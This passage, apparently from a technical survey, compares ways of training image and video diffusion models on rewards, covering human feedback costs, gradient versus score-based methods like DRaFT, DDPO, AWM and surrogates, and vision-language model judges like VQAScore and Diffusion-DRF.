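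Comparisons also help when every picture fails. If the prompt asks for three cars and neither picture has three, a pass/fail check gives both the same score, but a person can still prefer a picture of two cars to a picture of none.

One choice between two pictures carries only one bit of information at most. Picking the best of eight carries up to three bits and doesn't take four times as long. Marking pictures as good or bad is faster still, but it needs a clear criterion, such as "exactly five fingers". "Nicer lighting" is probably too vague.

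### How many judgments a person can give

At five seconds each, 50,000 ratings would take one person about 69 hours, or nearly nine working days without a break. Training on scores can easily need that many. FDFO's runs with automatic rewards used 432 pairs per round and reached their best picture quality at around 200 rounds, or 86,400 pairs.

| Run | Human judgments | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
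| HERO, one prompt | 512 marks | 43 minutes |
| HERO, hands | 1,152 marks | 1.6 hours |
| FDFO with a person | 3,200 comparisons | 4.4 hours |
| D3PO, hands | 5,000 tags | 6.9 hours |
| D3PO, safety | 10,000 tags | 13.9 hours |
| D3PO, match to the prompt | 40,000 comparisons | 55.6 hours |
| Hypothetical run | 50,000 ratings | 69.4 hours |
| FDFO with automatic rewards, 200 rounds | 86,400 comparisons | 120 hours |

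D3PO's largest run is close in size to the hypothetical one, and it took 16 people, or about three and a half hours each at this pace. One person could give the feedback for the smaller runs mostly because those runs had narrower goals. HERO and D3PO's hand experiment both trained on one prompt at a time.

Five seconds is a rough middle value. Hiranaka and colleagues timed their raters at about half a second per mark, plus 3 to 10 seconds to pick the best picture in a batch. At that speed, HERO's 512 marks take about five minutes and its 1,152 marks about eleven. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a test of image generators on realistic tasks, 22 annotators took 30 to 90 seconds per picture because they also recorded what was wrong with it. At one minute each, 50,000 ratings would take 833 hours.

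People also get tired, so *ImagenWorld* capped each annotator at 200 pictures a week. Its 22 annotators could therefore rate at most 4,400 a week, and 50,000 ratings would take them more than 11 weeks. HERO's raters each gave nearly as many marks in three rounds as this cap allows one annotator in two weeks, although marks that take half a second are presumably less tiring.

The rater also has to wait while the model trains. On the hand task, each round of HERO's training took about ten minutes when it updated all 20 sampling steps. Updating only the last few cut this to two and a half minutes, but nine rounds still meant about 22 minutes of waiting, twice as long as the marking took.

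Raters also disagree. Yan and Cheng note that judgments vary with the criteria, the raters' backgrounds and how the study asks the question. If, say, 15% of choices point the wrong way, they cancel another 15% and leave only 70% of the signal, so training needs roughly twice as many comparisons for the same reliability. Disagreement between raters raises the number of comparisons needed for a shared goal, but when the goal is one person's taste, only that person's own inconsistency adds noise.

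### Picking from several seeds

Best-of-n with a human judge takes the least human effort. The model generates pictures from several seeds, and a person picks the best one. At HERO's rating speeds, picking the best of ten takes under ten seconds.

Picking the best picture from several seeds improves only that picture, whereas training also improves later ones. On the blue rose prompt, a person had to look at 2.8 pictures on average to find a good one before HERO's training and 1.2 afterwards. That saves 1.6 looks per good rose, so the 512 marks HERO needs for training are recovered only after about 320 good roses. Picking from seeds is therefore better for someone who wants a single rose, while training is worth considering for someone who needs thousands.

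Rajagopalan and colleagues developed a method between the two, called MultiBO, for users who can't get any closer to the picture in their mind by changing the prompt. It leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts a few parameters that warp its internal features partway through sampling. Each round shows the user $K$ versions, and the user picks the closest. The method models the choice with the comparison formula from earlier, extended to $K$ pictures:

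$$P(\text{picks } w) = \frac{e^{f_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the user's unknown satisfaction with version $j$. A statistical model estimates $f$ and its uncertainty across all parameter settings, and uses both to choose the next $K$ versions. Rajagopalan and colleagues typically allow about 50 questions, which take about four minutes to answer at five seconds each, plus the wait between rounds. In their tests, a person tried to reproduce a chosen target picture, and 30 other people judged how close the results came. MultiBO beat five other methods, some of which used learned reward models. The test was probably easier than real use, where people have only a picture in mind, which may change as they see new versions.

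### Why steering can't wait for a person

Guidance needs a gradient at every sampling step, and a person can't supply one. Comparing two slightly different versions could give a crude direction, as in FDFO, but for most of the process the person would be comparing blurry estimates. Waiting for the person would also slow sampling. McAllister and colleagues measured about 13 milliseconds per picture for one network call of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a current GPU, so a five-second choice takes nearly 400 times as long as the call.

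Sequential Monte Carlo methods are also hard to run with a person as the reward. Feynman–Kac steering scores 20 pictures for every one it returns, and 16 of those are unfinished. It also needs scores on a meaningful scale, which people are bad at giving. SVDD makes about 1,000 queries per picture, which would take a person about 83 minutes at five seconds each.

Demon, the method of Yeh and colleagues, avoids the blur by finishing every candidate before judging it. It can work from comparisons alone, so a person could in principle do the judging. But with 16 candidates at each of 16 steps and up to 32 comparisons per step, one picture could take up to 512 comparisons, the same number of marks HERO uses to train a generator.

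## Whether a gradient is worth the objectives it rules out

Methods such as DRaFT can't train on a count of cars, the spelling on a sign or the score from a model behind an API. Their advocates accept this limit because they expect the gradient to make training much faster. Clark and colleagues claim that DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) reported that reinforcement learning converged faster, in about 1,000 steps compared with about 4,000 for DRaFT. Both reports can be accurate, because the first measures speed in reward queries and the second in training steps.

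### DRaFT's 200-fold advantage

In the experiment behind the claim, both methods trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. If DRaFT needed 200 times fewer, it would reach the same score after about 250 queries, or roughly 60 training steps of four images each.

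The DDPO curve in this comparison differs from the one in the original DDPO paper because that paper's code for the aesthetic reward had a bug. Kevin Black, DDPO's lead developer, reran the experiment, and Clark and colleagues used the corrected results, so the bug doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

DRaFT would probably still be more efficient than DDPO if we counted computation instead of reward queries. Both methods run the whole sampler to make an image, but DDPO then trains on many of the sampling steps, while the most efficient versions of DRaFT train only on the last one.

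The comparison is narrow, though. DRaFT's images collapsed into near-copies of one another in this experiment, so its measured speed partly reflects how quickly it reached that collapse. This is also the paper's only direct test against reinforcement learning, since the larger experiments on HPS v2 compare DRaFT with ReFL, noise optimization and best-of-16, but not with DDPO.

Clark and colleagues argue that even the collapse is useful, because a fast optimizer quickly exposes the flaws in a reward and so helps researchers fix it. That is a good reason for someone who designs rewards to use DRaFT, but it doesn't help someone who needs varied pictures from an existing reward.

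### The same contest with 1.5 million prompts

Zhang and colleagues, at Pinterest and MIT, trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts from real users. Their method is a version of DDPO with two main changes. It normalizes rewards over each batch, because DDPO's running average for each prompt doesn't work when most prompts appear only once. It also adds the ordinary denoising loss on captioned images to limit reward hacking. They reimplemented the competing methods and trained each on 128 GPUs until its reward stopped rising.

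Their batch sizes make it possible to work out several measures for the same two runs:

| Until convergence | DRaFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Pictures per step | 384 | 2,048 |
| Pictures in total | about 1.5 million | about 2.0 million |
| Weight updates | about 4,000 | about 5,000 |
| Hours on 128 GPUs | 8.4 | 12.1 |

Reinforcement learning beats DRaFT only on the number of steps, and DRaFT finishes in about 30% less time. Each reinforcement learning step uses more than five times as many pictures and, if a step means one full round of generating and training, updates the weights five times. DRaFT needs more steps because its backward pass through the judge and the decoder takes so much memory that only three pictures fit on a GPU, compared with 16 for reinforcement learning.

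The 200-fold figure also depends heavily on the set-up. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DRaFT used only a quarter fewer pictures than reinforcement learning, probably in part because they gave it far larger batches than its developers, Clark and colleagues, did. Clark and colleagues' long runs used 16 pictures per step for 10,000 steps, a total of 160,000 pictures, or about a tenth as many. A gradient from a few pictures is already informative, so a very large batch may waste queries.

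The best measure for comparing methods depends on the judge. If the judge is a small network or a program, generating the pictures takes most of the time, so GPU hours are the fairest measure. If every judgment requires money or a person's time, the number of queries matters most. DRaFT's largest claimed advantage is in the number of queries, but it needs a gradient from the judge, and slow and expensive judges are often people or models behind an API, which don't provide one. Large judges with public weights are the main exception.

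### Whether gradients cause more reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues also compared the quality of the results. The scores below are for prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The ranking is based on people's comparisons of pictures for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. A fifth method, RAFT, diverged during training and came last.

| Model | ImageReward (training reward) | LAION aesthetic | Rank with human raters |
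|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL reached by far the highest training reward in only 6.9 hours, so gradients were the fastest way to raise the reward even in this study. But raters preferred models with much lower scores. ReFL's pictures had too much detail and high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods with direct access to the reward model's gradient are more prone to hacking it.

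The ranking fits this hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. Unlike DRaFT, the reinforcement learning run also trained on captioned images from a set of 12 million, all with an aesthetic score above 6. This extra training could account for some of the difference between the two in both aesthetic scores and human preference. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their method, the pictures became grainier and less realistic. ReFL also had the extra training and still ranked fourth, which is better evidence for their view.

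Score-based methods also hack rewards when unconstrained, as DiffusionRVGE did when it filled pictures with large letters. A gradient may make hacking faster, but the constraint that keeps a model close to the original probably matters more than whether the method uses a gradient. Adjoint Matching, which uses the gradient and aims at a fixed target distribution, lost much less variety than DRaFT-1 at about the same HPS v2 score.

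### How much of the gap came from DDPO

DDPO's weaknesses don't necessarily apply to other methods that train on scores. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to DDPO.

Their main objection is that DDPO learns from unnecessarily noisy targets. In ordinary training, the network receives a noisy latent and learns to point towards the clean image behind it. Xue and colleagues prove that DDPO's update amounts to the same kind of training, except that the target is the next latent in the sampling chain, which still contains noise. The two targets agree on average, but each individual DDPO target is less accurate. Write $\rho_t = t/(1-t)$ for the ratio of noise to image at noise level $t$. If a step goes from level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the extra variance for each number in the latent works out as

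$$\frac{1}{t^2}\cdot\frac{\rho_s^2}{\rho_t^2-\rho_s^2}$$

A clean target has $s = 0$ and no extra variance. A step from 0.5 to 0.4, as in a 10-step sampler, adds 3.2 to the variance. The clean target's own variance at noise level 0.5 averages at most 4, so the noisy target increases the variance by at least 80%. With 20 steps, the next level is 0.45 and the extra variance is 8.1, which at least triples the total. A longer sampler also has more steps to average over, which partly offsets this. The proof assumes a sampler with about twice the noise strength of Flow-GRPO's, so these numbers are only a rough guide to Flow-GRPO. Xue and colleagues also trained small image generators from scratch with clean and noisy targets, and those trained on noisy targets took longer to reach the same quality.

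They also object that DDPO ties training to one type of noisy sampler, and that it optimizes a different objective from the one the generator originally learned. Their own method, AWM, avoids all three problems. It makes a group of 24 pictures for each prompt, computes each picture's advantage $A$ as in Flow-GRPO, mixes fresh noise $\epsilon$ into the finished latent $x_0$, and follows the gradient of

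$$A\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2$$

This is the ordinary flow-matching loss multiplied by the advantage, and it still needs only the scores. Training pulls the velocity towards pictures that scored above their group's average and pushes it away from those that scored below.

The time savings over Flow-GRPO, in total GPU hours, are large:

| Generator and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up |
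|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.89 in 416 h | 0.92 in 22 h | 19× |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01 in 956 h | 23.11 in 28 h | 35× |
| FLUX, text accuracy | 0.95 in 344 h | 0.95 in 40 h | 8.5× |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08 in 339 h | 23.08 in 50 h | 6.8× |

These ratios depend on which score is used as the target. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, AWM reached a PickScore of 23.11 in 28 hours but took 992 hours to reach 24.03. Flow-GRPO's drift penalty keeps the model near the original, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it lengthens training. AWM instead penalizes distance from a running average of the model's own recent weights, so the model can drift slowly away from the original over a long run.

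Much of the advantage that Clark and colleagues attributed to DRaFT's use of the gradient may have come from DDPO's own inefficiency, since DiffusionNFT and DiffusionRVGE also cut training time sharply while using only reward scores. Dividing the 200-fold figure by the 35-fold one wouldn't show how much of the advantage remains, because one counts queries on a 2022 generator and the other counts GPU hours on a newer one.

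Flow-GRPO's comparison doesn't settle the question either. The paper lists direct training on the reward's gradient as one of five main approaches to alignment, citing DRaFT, AlignProp and ReFL, but none of the rival update rules it tests, such as DPO, uses that gradient. One of them, reward-weighted regression, didn't improve during training, which is consistent with Black and colleagues' findings. Flow-GRPO's wide lead is therefore only over other ways of using scores and comparisons. AWM's main comparisons are also with score-based methods, so the gradient's advantage on current flow models remains largely unmeasured.

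### Which objectives a gradient really rules out

Zhang and colleagues trained on three rewards, and two of them have a usable gradient. ImageReward is a neural network. Their reward for composition is the average confidence with which an object detector finds each object in the prompt, much like the detector reward that Clark and colleagues used. The third reward needs more than one picture. For each prompt, the generator makes 16 portraits, and a classifier assigns each person to one of four skin-tone categories. The reward is the negative of

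$$\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(q_a - \tfrac14\right)^2}$$

where $q_a$ is the share of the 16 pictures in category $a$. If all 16 fall into one category, the value is 0.87. A split of 10, 2, 2 and 2 gives 0.43, and an even split gives 0. A small change to one portrait usually doesn't change its category, so the reward has no useful gradient. On prompts for 100 occupations, training lowered the value from 0.556 to 0.453. That is a real improvement, but the mix of skin tones was still far from even.

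A researcher could make this reward differentiable by replacing each hard category with the classifier's probabilities. The backward pass would then have to cover all 16 portraits together, which is difficult when only three fit on a GPU. Requiring a gradient therefore rules out fewer objectives than it first appears to, but the differentiable substitutes are often worse. As the car example showed, summed detector confidences can reward six smudges when the prompt asks for three cars.

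Scores also make it easier to combine objectives. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on all three rewards, and it kept 84% of the separately trained models' improvement on ImageReward, 66% on composition and 77% on skin-tone diversity. Training on ImageReward alone had worsened the skin-tone diversity measure from 0.567 to 0.659 (lower is better). Clark and colleagues also combined rewards, but the gradients differed so much in size that they weighted PickScore by 10, HPS v2 by 2 and the aesthetic score by 0.05, choosing these weights by looking at sample images. Methods that normalize scores avoid much of this tuning.

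### Learning a substitute for the judge

A surrogate can give a score-only judge a gradient. The developer generates pictures, collects their scores, and trains a network $\hat r$ to predict them by minimizing

$$\sum_j \big(\hat r(x_j) - r_j\big)^2$$

The generator can then train on the gradient of $\hat r$, as in DRaFT, and the developer needs the real judge only to collect new scores.

The surrogate $\hat r$ is reliable only for pictures like those it learned from. Suppose the prompt asks for three cars and the judge uses Flow-GRPO's counting reward, so pictures with zero, one, two and three cars score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the original generator never draws more than three, a surrogate that adds a third of a point per car fits all the data perfectly. It then predicts 1.33 for four cars and 2 for six, although the true scores are 2/3 and 0. A generator that follows this surrogate will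 draw too many cars. More pictures from the original generator won't correct the error, because none of them will have more than three cars.

With a fixed archive, the cautious approach is to subtract an estimate of the surrogate's uncertainty, so that unfamiliar pictures become less attractive. If the judge is still available, the developer can do the opposite and add it:

$$\hat r(x) + c\,u(x)$$

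Here $u(x)$ is the uncertainty and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. One way to estimate $u$ is to train several surrogates on different samples of the data and measure how much their scores differ. The scores will be similar for pictures of two cars but will probably differ for pictures of five. The bonus leads the generator to draw five cars, the judge gives those pictures a low score, and after a few such queries the next surrogate learns that more cars aren't always better.

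SEIKO (Uehara et al., 2024) alternates between generating pictures, querying the judge, refitting the surrogate, and training the generator on the surrogate plus an uncertainty bonus. The surrogate is also uncertain about pure static, so the bonus alone would reward broken pictures. SEIKO therefore adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. SQDF, a more recent method, also pairs a surrogate with an uncertainty bonus when the judge returns only scores.

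Generators that make a picture in a few steps suit gradient training well, since the chain from the reward back to the weights is short. They suit DDPO less well, because a few steps leave little randomness to reinforce. TDM-R1 therefore trains a surrogate on the judge's scores and uses it to train the generator, so the generator can learn from rewards such as object counts.

DiffusionRVGE's regression can be seen as a very small surrogate for the judge. A fitted line is a crude model, but the method uses it only once and only near the images it was fitted to.

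### Estimating the gradient from scores

A developer can also estimate the gradient by trial and error, without training another model. The method adds small random changes $\xi_k$ to a set of numbers $z$, scores the results and averages the changes, each weighted by its effect on the score:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big[r(z+\mu\xi_k) - r(z)\big]\,\xi_k$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials and $\mu$ is the size of the changes. If the reward is smooth, the average of many such estimates is close to the true gradient, but a single estimate is very noisy when $z$ has many entries. For a nearly linear reward, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{m/(m+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in $z$. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 entries, so 16 trials give a cosine of about 0.03 and 1,000 trials give about 0.24.

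Direct noise optimization can reduce how much has to be estimated, because the generator is differentiable even when the judge isn't. It needs to estimate only how the score depends on the finished picture, and can then use the generator's exact gradient to carry that estimate back to the starting noise. Null-TTA (Kim, Gouk and Hospedales), which optimizes the embedding of the empty prompt, can also work from estimated gradients.

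With a pass/fail reward, the estimate $\hat g$ is still zero if no small change adds the missing car, as with FDFO's pairs of similar pictures. Larger changes make it more likely that one of them passes, but they also make the estimate less accurate for rewards that vary smoothly.

### File size by three routes

A JPEG encoder divides a picture into small blocks, converts each block into frequency values, rounds them and compresses the result. Most tiny changes to the picture leave the rounded values and the number of bits unchanged, so JPEG file size has no useful gradient.

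DDPO uses the actual file size as the reward, so the objective is exact and the developer doesn't need to know how JPEG works. However, it needs a large number of pictures.

For DRaFT, Clark and colleagues rewrote JPEG compression and decompression as differentiable operations, but they didn't train on file size. They fixed the compression ratio at 4 and rewarded pictures that survived with little damage:

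$$r(x) = -\,\|x - d(c(x))\|^2$$

where $c$ compresses the picture and $d$ restores it. Simple pictures lose less detail at a fixed ratio, so this reward favours the same kind of picture. The trained model drew plain backgrounds of one colour and smooth objects, much as DDPO's did. But once a picture comes through compression almost intact, the reward has little left to gain, whereas its file could still shrink. When Clark and colleagues reversed the reward and trained for too long, the pictures filled with fine texture and lost their meaning, and an octopus grew more than eight arms.

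Null-TTA can optimize the file size of a single picture without retraining the generator. It tries perturbations, compresses the results and compares their file sizes, so it keeps DDPO's exact objective. With 16 trials at each of 50 sampling steps, for example, one picture would take 800 compressions. Compression is fast, but the decoder must first turn each trial into pixels, and all of this must be repeated for every picture.

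| Route | What it optimizes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | the actual file size | many pictures during training |
| DRaFT | damage at a fixed compression ratio | a hand-written differentiable JPEG |
| Null-TTA | the actual file size | many trials for every picture |

JPEG compression is an easy case for DRaFT because engineers understand the algorithm completely and can write a differentiable version of it. This would be much harder for a reward function that counts cars in a crowded street, and it is impossible for one whose workings are secret.

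### The advice from 2024

In their 2024 tutorial, Uehara and colleagues broadly recommend backpropagating through the reward when an accurate, differentiable one is available. For black-box rewards, they recommend policy-gradient methods such as DDPO, or a learned differentiable reward if queries are expensive. When the reward is learned from a fixed archive, they advise guarding against images unlike those in the archive.

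Later work supports the first recommendation on speed, but shows how much it depends on the reward being accurate. ReFL was the fastest way to raise ImageReward in Zhang and colleagues' study, yet human raters ranked it near the bottom. A differentiable JPEG is accurate on every image because it is a formula, whereas a preference model is a network trained on a limited set of pictures and stops being accurate as training moves the generator away from them. Few of the rewards that people most want to optimize therefore stay accurate for long, unless a penalty or early stopping keeps the generator close to its starting point.

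The advice on black-box rewards still holds in principle, but the recommended algorithm is outdated. AWM, DiffusionNFT and DiffusionRVGE all train on scores alone and are much faster than Flow-GRPO, which is in the same family as DDPO. This weakens the case for a surrogate when queries take little time or money, because a developer can now train on the scores directly with a moderate amount of compute. Surrogates still make sense when each query takes a lot of either, and for few-step generators.

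The gradient is still worth using for someone who has a preference model's weights and wants generally more attractive pictures, provided something limits the drift. For counting, spelling or any goal that may change later, I would use scores, because they are more flexible and nobody has measured the gradient's speed advantage against the newest score-based methods.

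## Which methods can use a vision-language model as the judge

A vision-language model (VLM) can assess almost anything a developer can phrase as a question, such as how many cars are in a street or whether a straw looks bent in a glass of water. Many VLMs have public weights, but whether a gradient method such as DRaFT can train on one also depends on how the developer turns the model's output into a score.

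A vision-language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one token, usually the most likely or a random draw. The probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so they have a gradient, but a small change in the pixels usually leaves the picked token the same. If the model is counting cars, darkening one pixel on a bumper might lower the probability of "two" from 0.700 to 0.699, and the model would still write "two". A score therefore has to be computed from the probabilities, not the written text, to have a useful gradient.

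| How the developer gets a score | Gradient for the image? | Methods that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a written description with the prompt | No | Training on scores, selection, stored comparisons |
| Read the probability of the answer "Yes" | Yes, with the weights | All of these, plus DRaFT, guidance and noise optimization |
| Add a scoring head to the model | Yes, with the weights | The same as for "Yes" |
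| Let the model reason in writing, then give a number | Only if the reasoning stays fixed | In practice, the same as for a description |
| Query a closed model behind an API | No | The same as for a description, at a price per query |

### Comparing a description with the prompt

Black and colleagues had LLaVA, an open VLM, answer the question "what is happening in this image?" and used the answer's similarity to the prompt as DDPO's reward. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn every token into a vector. The version they chose finds the best match in the description for each token of the prompt and averages the results:

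$$r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\; u_i\cdot w_j$$

Here $u_i$ are the vectors of the prompt's $m$ tokens and $w_j$ are those of the description, all scaled to length 1. Suppose the prompt is "three cars on the street" and LLaVA writes "two cars on a street". Most words match almost exactly, and "three" is paired with "two". Number words tend to have similar vectors, so the missing car probably lowers the score only slightly.

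The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. After training, the pictures matched the prompts much better, and the improvement carried over to new animals and to a new activity, taking an exam. Nearly all the pictures also became cartoon-like, although no one had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing human things are mostly cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

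Counting went worse because the generator learned to write the number into the picture when a prompt asked for a given number of animals. One image showed eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA took the count from the lettering.

FDFO would struggle with a reward of this kind, because two similar pictures will often get the same description and so the same score.

### The probability of "Yes"

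VQAScore, which Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids written text. It gives a VLM the picture and a question about whether the picture matches the prompt, and the score is the probability of the answer "Yes". McAllister and colleagues built a similar reward for FDFO from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with 7 billion weights:

$$r = \frac{100}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{Yes}}-\ell_{\text{No}})}}$$

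The numbers $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{No}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two answers, before it converts them into probabilities. The reward is 88 if $\ell_{\text{Yes}}$ is 2 higher than $\ell_{\text{No}}$, and 12 if it is 2 lower. Unlike a count, this reward can rise gradually as a half-hidden third car becomes clearer, so two similar pictures nearly always get different scores.

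The differences in reward shrink when the judge strongly favors one answer. If "No" leads by 8 for one picture and by 7 for a similar one, the rewards are 0.03 and 0.09. If "No" leads by 0.5 for one and "Yes" leads by 0.5 for the other, the rewards are 38 and 62. FDFO scales its updates by the difference, so prompts that the generator fails badly should have almost no effect on training. Gradient methods can avoid this by using the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which stays steep when that probability is very low.

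On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the VLM reward was harder to optimize than PickScore, and FDFO's lead over Flow-GRPO widened. Compared with training on PickScore, training on the VLM alone raised an independent measure of how well images match their prompts much more, but raised HPS v2 less. Training on PickScore plus a tenth of the VLM score gave the best results on both measures. All three rewards made the images less varied, PickScore fastest and the VLM slowest.

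### Scoring heads

HPSv3 uses a VLM, but its scoring head computes a number directly from the model's internal features, without using any generated text. The score is differentiable with respect to the image's pixels, so Feng and colleagues could train on it with ReFL and AlignProp.

The head makes the judge less flexible, though. A developer can change a yes/no question from general quality to the number of cars by editing a sentence, but HPSv3 can only predict which picture people prefer, so a different objective would need new labels.

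### Reasoning first, then a number

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, fine-tuned Qwen VLMs to judge pictures from their own generator. The judges reason in writing and score each picture from 1 to 5. The reward is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p(s)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 2, 0.3 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 4, the reward is 2.5, although the most likely written score is 2. Two pictures that would both get a written score of 2 can therefore have different rewards, which matters for a method that learns from differences within a group.

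The average score has a gradient with respect to the image only while the reasoning stays fixed. If the model has written "only two cars are visible", making a third car slightly clearer won't change that sentence, which strongly affects the score. The gradient would therefore miss the main way the image affects its score. Xu and colleagues don't need this gradient because they train with a form of GRPO.

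They use separate judges for match to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. The prompt-match judge first checks whether the picture has the right objects in the right number, then checks their attributes, positions and actions. A picture that fails the first check gets a low score regardless of the rest, so this judge is stricter than PickScore about missing objects, such as a car.

Xu and colleagues also compared a judge trained on human ratings from 1 to 5 with one trained on human choices between pairs. They report that the judge trained on ratings led to better pictures, and they attribute this to the extra information in an absolute score. This is surprising, because people tend to compare more consistently than they rate. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and the instructions for the two tasks differed. Raters were told to put match to the prompt first when comparing pairs,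 but to score quality and fidelity when rating single pictures.

The finished model scored 57.84 on the developers' own benchmark, 2.61 points above the original. Its Elo rating on a text-to-image leaderboard rose by 78 points to 1193, which means it would win about 61% of comparisons with the original under the standard Elo formula. These gains come from the whole pipeline, including a last stage that merges the generation and editing models, so they don't show how much the VLM judges added.

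### Closed models

A closed vision-language model returns text, and perhaps token probabilities, but never a gradient. It can still serve as the judge for selection, for training on scores if the developer can pay for the queries, and for training on stored comparisons. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) cites earlier work that trained a video generator with DPO on preferences from Google's Gemini.

In one test, the best open VLM judged pictures almost as well as a closed one. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (Luo, Granskog and colleagues, 2025) compared several VLMs' judgments of 1,200 pictures with one person's right-or-wrong marks. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o agreed with the person 81.8% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the best open model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, and 72.5% for the older LLaVA. However, marks from one person are weak evidence, and closed models have improved a lot since GPT-4o.

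Noise Projection, which adapts the starting noise to the prompt, reduces the number of VLM queries by training a small surrogate model to imitate the VLM's scores from 0 to 9.

### Training an image generator through the answer

Luo and colleagues use the gradient of a VLM's answer to train an image generator. They choose the question $q$ and the desired answer in advance, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid x, q, a_{<i})$$

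where $a_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $a_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and $x$ the picture. The answer is usually just "Yes", so the sum has one term. If the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.11. The VLM never has to write anything, and the gradient survives.

Most of the experiments use FLUX Schnell as a one-step generator, so the gradient passes through only one model call. For multi-step generators, the method adds noise to a finished image and passes the gradient through a single denoising call, much like DRaFT-LV. Training updates LoRA weights for up to 100 rounds, which takes at most three minutes on one 80 GB GPU.

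The VLM also accepts instructions drawn on the image. To set the height of the horizon, Luo and colleagues draw a red line across the generated image and ask whether the horizon lines up with it. Training reduced the average distance between the horizon and the line from 22.0% of the image height to 17.1%. Rewriting the prompt reduced it to 19.2%, so the extra gain from training was small.

They also tested knowledge that prompts leave unstated, such as that a pen in a glass of water should look bent. CommonsenseT2I is a benchmark of 150 pairs of such prompts. GPT-4o wrote the questions, Idefics2 (an open VLM) supplied the gradient, and GPT-4o graded the results. The table shows the percentage correct:

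| Generator | Short prompt | Short prompt, trained | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten prompt, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 24.4 | 44.5 | 50.7 | 62.0 |
| FLUX Dev | 17.8 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 58.2 |

Training helped in every comparison, but rewriting the prompt without any training helped more, and doing both worked best. Using Idefics2 instead of LLaVA as the judge improved the result by 14.5 points. GPT-4o's questions covered the intended fact 82% of the time. Questions written from the benchmark's answers raised the gain over the short prompt from 20.1 to 28.2 points.

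Luo and colleagues say their method needs much less compute than reinforcement learning, because DDPO needed at least four hours and 50,000 images. This overstates the advantage, since each of their runs covers only one prompt and one question. At three minutes per run, 300 prompts would take 15 hours on one GPU. DDPO's four hours were on a much larger machine, but they produced one generator for all its prompts. Weights trained with Luo and colleagues' method do transfer to other prompts to some extent. After training on a living room seen from a robot vacuum cleaner's viewpoint, the generator used the same low viewpoint for an art museum and a parking lot.

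### Diffusion-DRF

Diffusion-DRF (January 2026) extends this idea from a one-word answer to whole explanations. It trains a video generator (Wan2.1, with 1.3 billion weights), so its results may not carry over to images.

The simple version asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B only whether the video matches the prompt, and uses the answer's log-probability as the reward. The gradient runs back through the VLM, the decoder and the last few sampling steps, as in DRaFT-K.

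The full version prepares its questions and answers before training:

1. A language model breaks a video's caption into objects, attributes, actions and relations, and turns them into yes/no questions about match to the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality.
2. The VLM writes a reference answer to each question, consisting of "Yes" and an explanation of fewer than 50 words. For physics and quality, it answers about a real video with the same caption.
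3. The developers keep a caption only if all its reference answers are "Yes". This left 5,077 captions out of about 25,000, with 24,252 questions.

During training, the generator makes a video from the caption, and the VLM computes how probable the stored answers would be for this new video. For physics and quality it also receives the real video as a standard. The loss is the average over all tokens of all the answers:

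$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_t \log p\big(y_{i,t}\mid c_i,\,y_{i,<t}\big)$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the stored answer to question $i$, $T$ is the total number of tokens, and $c_i$ contains the question and the videos. The model predicts each token given the stored text before it, so a poor prediction early in an answer can't affect later predictions.

If the stored answer is "Yes, three cars are parked by the kerb", the tokens "three" and "parked" each have their own probability and gradient. The gradient for "three" should respond to the number of cars, but because "parked" also affects the reward, a video of three moving cars would lose reward even though it satisfies the prompt. The developers acknowledge that the method penalizes correct videos whose explanation would be worded differently.

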